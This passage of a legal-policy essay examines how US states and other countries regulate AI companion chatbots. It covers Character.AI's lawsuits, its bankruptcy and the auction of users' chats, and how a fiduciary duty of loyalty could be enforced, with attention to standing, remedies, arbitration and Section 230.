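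Other countries differ on whether to protect adults. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social life a design goal. The draft covers users of all ages and adds a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Australia has focused on the content children see. Industry codes registered by its eSafety Commissioner, in force since March 2026, require companion providers to keep minors away from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort the behaviour of people of any age and are likely to cause significant harm. Like the American privacy bills, it would probably not help a user whose only loss was that she had given up her choir.

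### A technique that no statute lists

Suppose a provider discovers that people talk longer if its companion answers only half of what they ask, so it trains the companion to do this for everyone. A user who wants advice about a quarrel with her sister gets one sensible suggestion and has to write again for the next. The average evening conversation grows by twenty minutes, renewals rise by 3%, and users go to bed later. The companion never flatters anyone, pleads with them or mentions leaving.

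If the user is sixteen, none of the laws lists half-answers as a restricted feature. Someone suing under Oregon's law would have to argue that they are a system of rewards. Under Washington's law, a plaintiff would have to argue that they prolong an emotional relationship and not just a conversation. New York's attorney general can add features to the state's list, but only those that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and a half-answer does not obviously do either. California's two-hour limit would at least cap the time she lost, unless her parents had lifted it.

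The engagement rules in these laws would not protect the retired teacher once her provider had checked her age. A duty of care or product liability would not help her much, because twenty minutes of lost sleep is hardly an injury. A duty of loyalty would cover her case, because the provider made its product worse for her to keep her using it longer. The duty in the Virginia committee's version of SB 796 would probably be enough, even though it required some detriment to the user.

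The user would still have to prove why the provider chose to give her incomplete answers. In a transcript, they look like any other short replies, which many people prefer. This also makes it hard to add the technique to a list of restricted features, because a ban on incomplete answers would be absurd without a test of the provider's reasons. The evidence of those reasons would be in the provider's training instructions and A/B tests. Under SB 1119, auditors will have access to the documents they need, but only to check compliance with that law. They would have no reason to ask about incomplete answers unless the law also contained a duty of loyalty.

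## Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy, and how a duty could be enforced

Families began suing Character.AI in 2024. By December 2026 the company had filed for bankruptcy and auctioned its app, and no family's case had been decided at trial. Nobody accused the company in court of breaching a fiduciary duty, but its lawsuits and sale are the best available test of who could enforce such a duty, what evidence they could use, and what would be left for them to recover.

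### The families' lawsuits

In October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell died, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

Her main claims were for product liability and negligence. She argued that the chatbot had a defective design and that the company had failed to warn users and their parents. She also accused the company of deceptive trade practices and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit it should give up. None of these was a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. Negligence law recognises "special relationships", such as a school's with its pupils, in which one party must protect the other, but these create a duty of care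 rather than a duty of loyalty.

At least seven families eventually sued Character.AI, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company settled five suits in January 2026, according to *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (Novara Media, 2026). Garcia's suit was formally dismissed that October. The settlements spared the families a trial, but they also lost the best chance to make the company explain how it trained its chatbots.

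A loyalty claim would have added little to Garcia's case. She would have had to show that the company designed the chatbot to hold on to users like Sewell for its own gain. She could then have recovered what the company earned from him, even if a jury decided that something else had caused his death. That would have been a few months' subscription fees, whereas her wrongful death claim sought compensation for losing her son. A loyalty claim would matter more to someone like the retired teacher, who has no injury that negligence or product liability law would recognise.

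### The states' lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, of unfair and deceptive practices. It comes close to alleging disloyalty, because it claims the company designed its characters to entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

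The opening pages of the complaint support this mostly with public statements. In a 2023 interview, for instance, Shazeer recalled wanting to "launch as fast as we can". The remark suggests carelessness more than a conflict of interest. To prove that the company knowingly chose engagement over children's wellbeing, Kentucky would need to know what the company measured and which versions it rejected.

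Kentucky seeks remedies including an injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, according to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*. As under New York's new law, disgorgement would not require the company to be a fiduciary.

Pennsylvania took a different approach in May 2026, accusing the company of practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes the state's licensing law, under which a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. This rule is as strict as fiduciary law, but it protects users only from chatbots that pose as doctors.

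States have also begun to sue OpenAI, the provider most people use for companionship. In October 2026, eight of them sued the company over ChatGPT's effect on children, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)).

### The sale of the app

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims on them, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

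Those assets included users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes with characters that posed as therapists. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

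Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy, forty attorneys general filed a notice in court warning that a buyer could reverse the limits the company had voluntarily placed on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also set nine conditions for any sale, but the company's draft sale contract included none of them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

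On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed a day earlier, as the opening bidder for its app. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI gave assurances about consent and age checks, but they would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after the sale.

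By then 42 attorneys general had joined the coalition. They asked the court to reject the bidder and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. They also complained that the company had told bidders about safety failures it had not disclosed to the court, the states or its users. The judge allowed the bid as the opening offer in the auction, on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

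Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling user data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the app so that users can keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

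Leaving out minors' accounts is a substantial concession, but it covers only children the company can identify. Kentucky alleges that children got around the company's age limits by giving false birth dates. The exclusion also does not settle what should happen to models the company may have trained on children's chats.

### Who could sue for disloyalty

A legislature that imposed a duty of loyalty would have to decide who could enforce it. North Carolina's SB 963, which would impose one on chatbot providers, would let both the state's attorney general and injured users enforce it. The federal Data Care Act would leave enforcement to the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), not users.

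The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they made money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they tested for harm. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The Supreme Court weakened the FTC's power to recover money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which held that the provision the agency mainly used to sue in federal court did not let it make companies repay their gains. If Congress wanted the FTC to seek disgorgement under a loyalty statute, the statute would need to grant that power expressly.

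Attorneys general have been more active, and they can work together across party lines, as they did in the bankruptcy. But they choose their cases, and so far they have focused on children. An adult with a less serious complaint would probably have to file her own lawsuit.

### A breach without an injury

Ordinary fiduciary law does not require a beneficiary to prove a loss, but federal courts hear claims only from plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing.

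The Supreme Court applied this rule to fiduciaries in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020). Two retired bank employees accused their pension plan's managers of disloyal and careless investments that had lost about $750 million. Both retirees were still receiving their full pensions and were legally entitled to the same payments however the investments performed. The Court held, 5 to 4, that they could not sue because winning or losing the case would not change what they received.

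A companion provider would compare the teacher to those pensioners, since she paid for a companion and got one. She has a better answer than they had, because she could argue that her provider had secretly turned the product against her or misused something she told it in confidence. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court accepted that non-monetary harms can support a federal lawsuit if they closely resemble harms that courts have traditionally recognised. It gave the disclosure of private information as an example, so a breach of confidence might qualify. A user who encountered a disloyal design but ignored it probably could not sue in federal court.

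State courts can have looser standing rules than federal courts. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that the state's constitution does not require an injury in fact when a statute gives people a right to sue. But the North Carolina General Assembly's SB 963 restores the requirement by limiting private suits to anyone who "suffers injury in fact". Deleting those words would let users sue over the breach itself. The sponsors may have wanted to prevent suits by people with no real grievance, but they could have done so by requiring plaintiffs to have used the disloyal feature.

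The attorney general does not face this problem, because SB 963 lets the state sue whenever the attorney general has reason to believe a provider is violating the duty. A public case could therefore stop a disloyal design before it hurts anyone.

### What would prove it

The best evidence of why a provider chose a design would be its training instructions, A/B test records and internal messages.

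A plaintiff can demand such records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. But to survive an early motion to dismiss, she must first describe a plausible breach, which she may not be able to do if she has seen only her own chats. Attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue, which is one of their main advantages over users.

The bankruptcy suggests that companies can produce such information when they have a reason to. Character.AI briefed bidders on its safety failures. It also told its proposed buyer, according to Jones, that it had records identifying, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents applied to it. A company could presumably give a regulator the same information.

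A statute could also require providers to keep test results and record why they released each version. If a provider destroyed these records or never kept them, a court could then presume that the design was disloyal. Without such a rule, a provider with poor records would be harder to sue than one with good records.

Independent audits could find disloyal designs that no user had noticed, as long as the auditors could see the provider's objectives and test results. An auditor paid by the provider has a conflict of interest, so a regulator should choose the auditor or at least be able to reject the provider's choice.

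### What a court could order

An injunction is the most obvious remedy, since most users would want the provider to remove the disloyal feature. A court can easily write one when the feature is a separate component. It could also forbid a provider from using retention as a training target, but an order to stop "exploiting loneliness" would be too vague to enforce.

Statutory damages would give each user a fixed sum without proof of the exact loss. They can far exceed disgorgement. In the earlier example of the "one more thing" reply to goodbyes, disgorgement would take the extra $1,500 a month that the reply earned the provider, while statutory damages could go to each of the 500 users left dependent by the version that used it.

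After a year, disgorgement would cost the provider $18,000. That would only leave it as well off as if it had used the plain goodbye, so a provider that expected to escape detection half the time would still profit on average. Under SB 963, a user who won her case would receive her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. If a court counted one violation per person and all 500 dependent users lived in North Carolina and won, the provider would owe them at least $500,000. Nineteen successful claims a year would make the hook unprofitable, even before the provider paid the users' legal fees.

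These claims would be hard to win, because each user must still show that the violation injured her, and most of the 500 would have become dependent even without the hook. A user might do better to seek compensation for the extra time she spent because of the hook, or for part of the subscription price.

SB 963 also does not define a violation. If every hooked goodbye counted separately, a user who said goodnight 300 times in a year could claim $300,000, and the 500 users together could claim $150 million from a provider with annual revenue of about $800,000. In 2023, Illinois's highest court held that each scan of a worker's fingerprint was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. The defendant, White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law the next year to allow one recovery per person, and a loyalty statute should include that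 limit from the start.

A court could also order a provider to delete data or models. The attorneys general cite two FTC cases as precedents, according to Jones. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy children's data and any models built with it. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had to destroy models built with users' biometric information. An order to delete only the chats would let a company keep models built with data it had no right to use.

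Deleting a model is a harsh remedy for companion AI, though, because users are attached to the model. Deleting it overnight could distress the people the court meant to protect, much as Replika's update did. A court could instead give the provider time to retrain from a version that predates the violation, and require it to warn users. Immediate deletion makes more sense for models the provider uses only for research, or for a reward model used to select whichever reply keeps people talking.

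### Arbitration and waivers

Many companies' terms of service require disputes to go to a private arbitrator and forbid customers to sue as a group. In September 2025, a mother from Texas told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to force her family's claims into arbitration. She said the company had relied on terms that her son supposedly accepted at fifteen and that capped its liability at $100.

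Under SB 963, no agreement can waive users' rights and remedies, but this would probably not prevent forced arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration clauses, and the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that it also overrode a state rule protecting customers' right to bring class actions. If a state enacted Richards and colleagues' model law, the law's ban on forced arbitration would face the same problem.

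Congress made an exception in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and sexual harassment, and it could make another for loyalty claims. Until it does, states have to rely partly on public enforcement. An arbitration clause binds only those who agree to it, so it does not prevent an attorney general from suing over the same conduct. Children can also generally withdraw from contracts they signed as minors, but this does not help the teacher.

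### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability as the publisher of information someone else provided. Because of this, people defamed on a social network can usually sue only the person who wrote the post.

Section 230's protection fits companion AI poorly because the provider's own model writes the replies. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. It might have had a stronger Section 230 argument about its characters, many of which users created. If a user creates a possessive girlfriend character who begs people not to leave, the provider could argue that the possessiveness came from that user.

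A loyalty claim can avoid most of this dispute by challenging the provider's own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that let users display their speed on photos, after three young men died in a high-speed car crash. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the company, because the claim concerned its own design, not what its users had published. Training a model for retention, or promoting whichever characters keep people talking longest, is also the provider's own conduct. Section 230 is a more serious obstacle if the only complaint is that a character written by another user was clingy.

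### The limits of regulators and the cost of watching

Regulators may lack the staff to examine a language model. SB 963 would give North Carolina's Department of Justice a good deal of new work but appropriates only a single payment of $50,000, to publicise the licensing provisions.

Some of this work need not be expensive. An attorney general's office could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test of how companion apps respond to goodbyes, then demand documents only from providers whose apps show suspicious patterns. Legislators could also charge providers for audits, or let states share examiners.

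Monitoring users to protect them creates a different problem, which trade groups raised in Virginia. For example, Character.AI included its risk scores for users in the data it put up for sale, whatever its reasons for flagging them.

The best reply is to limit what providers collect and how long they keep it. A provider can look for signs of immediate danger without storing a permanent score, and it can test for dependence with anonymous surveys of a sample of users. The law should also forbid providers from transferring safety records to a buyer for any purpose other than safety.

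### What protected the chats

Character.AI's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer users' information if the business was sold. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley).

The chatbots were much clearer. One told a user who asked about privacy that it would not share anything "unless you give the okay". Another, posing as a therapist in a test by two consumer groups, said that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". These statements would matter under Marks's test, which considers what a system says about itself in deciding what its provider has undertaken. They come close to promising confidentiality, although a provider could reply that users knew they were talking to fictional characters.

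Bankruptcy law protects personal data mainly when the company's own policy forbids transferring it to outsiders. The company can then sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after a consumer privacy ombudsman is appointed, and only if it finds that nobody has shown the sale would violate other laws.

The policy in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy is the one that counts. Character.AI had updated its policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer, so the US Trustee wanted it to explain what earlier versions had told users about a sale. If the update introduced the permission to transfer chats, the company would have weakened its users' protection shortly before that protection could have hindered a sale. A fiduciary would need their informed consent to do that. On 18 November the US Trustee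 appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman. She can advise the judge, who decides what the company may sell and on what terms.

The closest precedent is 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt in March 2025. States wanted it to get each customer's express consent before selling their genetic data, but the company said this was impractical with 13 million customers. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several states dropped their opposition in return for safeguards, including a permanent right to have data deleted. The court approved the sale to a buyer controlled by 23andMe's founder, and the sale closed that July.

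### Whether fiduciary status would have kept the chats from creditors

Fiduciary status alone would probably not have put the chats beyond creditors' reach. Bankruptcy law excludes property that a company holds in trust for someone else, so if a law firm fails, its creditors cannot take the money in its clients' accounts. But not every fiduciary is a trustee. A doctor, for example, owes duties to patients but may still own the paper their records are written on. It is also unclear whether anyone can hold conversation data in trust.

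A loyalty statute could protect the chats more directly by making an unauthorised sale illegal. The states could then argue that the sale violated other law, which a judge must consider when an ombudsman is involved. SB 963 would support that argument because it requires providers to protect users' best interests when giving outsiders access to personal information, and to obtain renewed consent for material changes to their terms of service. But the parties could still dispute whether a particular sale breaches a general duty of loyalty, so a specific rule against transferring chats without each user's consent would be safer.

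Loyalty would not necessarily mean blocking the sale. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may want to keep talking to it, and erasing everything to protect her privacy would take her companion away. A loyal provider would ask its users what they want. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley quotes, thinks users should at least have to opt in before the buyer gets their data.

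23andMe's objection that this is impractical is weaker for Character.AI. Most of 23andMe's customers had taken one test and had little reason to come back. Character.AI's users spend an average of two hours a day on the app, according to the US Trustee's filing, so the company could ask them the next time they log in and delete the chats of anyone who had not answered after a reasonable period. This would reduce what a buyer would pay, and creditors would receive less.

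A statutory duty would also bind the new owner. The buyer's November contract called for a court order that imposed no obligations on the buyer beyond those it had agreed to. The company now says in a blog post that the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards, but users would have trouble enforcing that statement. Under a loyalty statute, any company would owe the duty from the day it began running the app, even if the contract didn't include it.

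Damages are less useful once a provider has run out of money. Bankruptcy automatically pauses private lawsuits, and users with claims must usually share whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors. States can continue suits to stop unlawful conduct, but they cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky has also sued the founders personally, so it may be able to collect from them if it can prove that they directed the conduct.

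### Private suits, regulators and licences

| | Private suit | Regulator's suit | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it can start | After a user suspects a breach | After a complaint or investigation | Before the product goes on sale |
| Proof of injury | Usually required | Usually not required | Not required |
| Access to company records | Discovery, if the case survives dismissal and arbitration | Formal demands for documents | Routine inspections |
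| Main weakness | Small claims that few people bring | Limited staff and changing priorities | No agreed standard for a good companion |

Private suits work best after a serious injury, when a family has a reason to sue and enough at stake to attract a lawyer. The families' cases against Character.AI led to settlements and prompted several states to investigate. Private suits are a poor way to find subtle disloyalty, because the user may never learn of it. A statute that provided a modest fixed award and covered legal fees would help, as long as it limited each person to one award.

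A regulator is better placed to enforce the duty as a whole. But it may do nothing, so users should keep their own right to sue.

Licensing would catch problems earliest, but it is hard to justify for every companion. The controlled trials that North Carolina's bill requires make sense for an app that claims to treat depression. Nobody has an equivalent test for a companion that plays a pirate captain, and the cost of trials would drive out small providers before it hurt large ones like OpenAI. The bill also leaves gaps in enforcement. Its $50,000 fine applies to breaches of the disclosure and inspection rules, but the clause does not mention operating without a licence, and the bill does not explain how the state could revoke one.

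A lighter form of licensing, requiring providers to register with the state and keep records of their tests, would avoid most of these costs. It could also require licensees to carry liability insurance, as North Carolina's bill would, so that users with valid claims would not depend on what a bankrupt company had left. It would also have given states more say in the auction, because Smirks and Pangs would have had to register before running the app. A state could have asked who owned Smirks and Pangs and what it planned to do with the chats, without waiting for a bankruptcy judge to order an answer.
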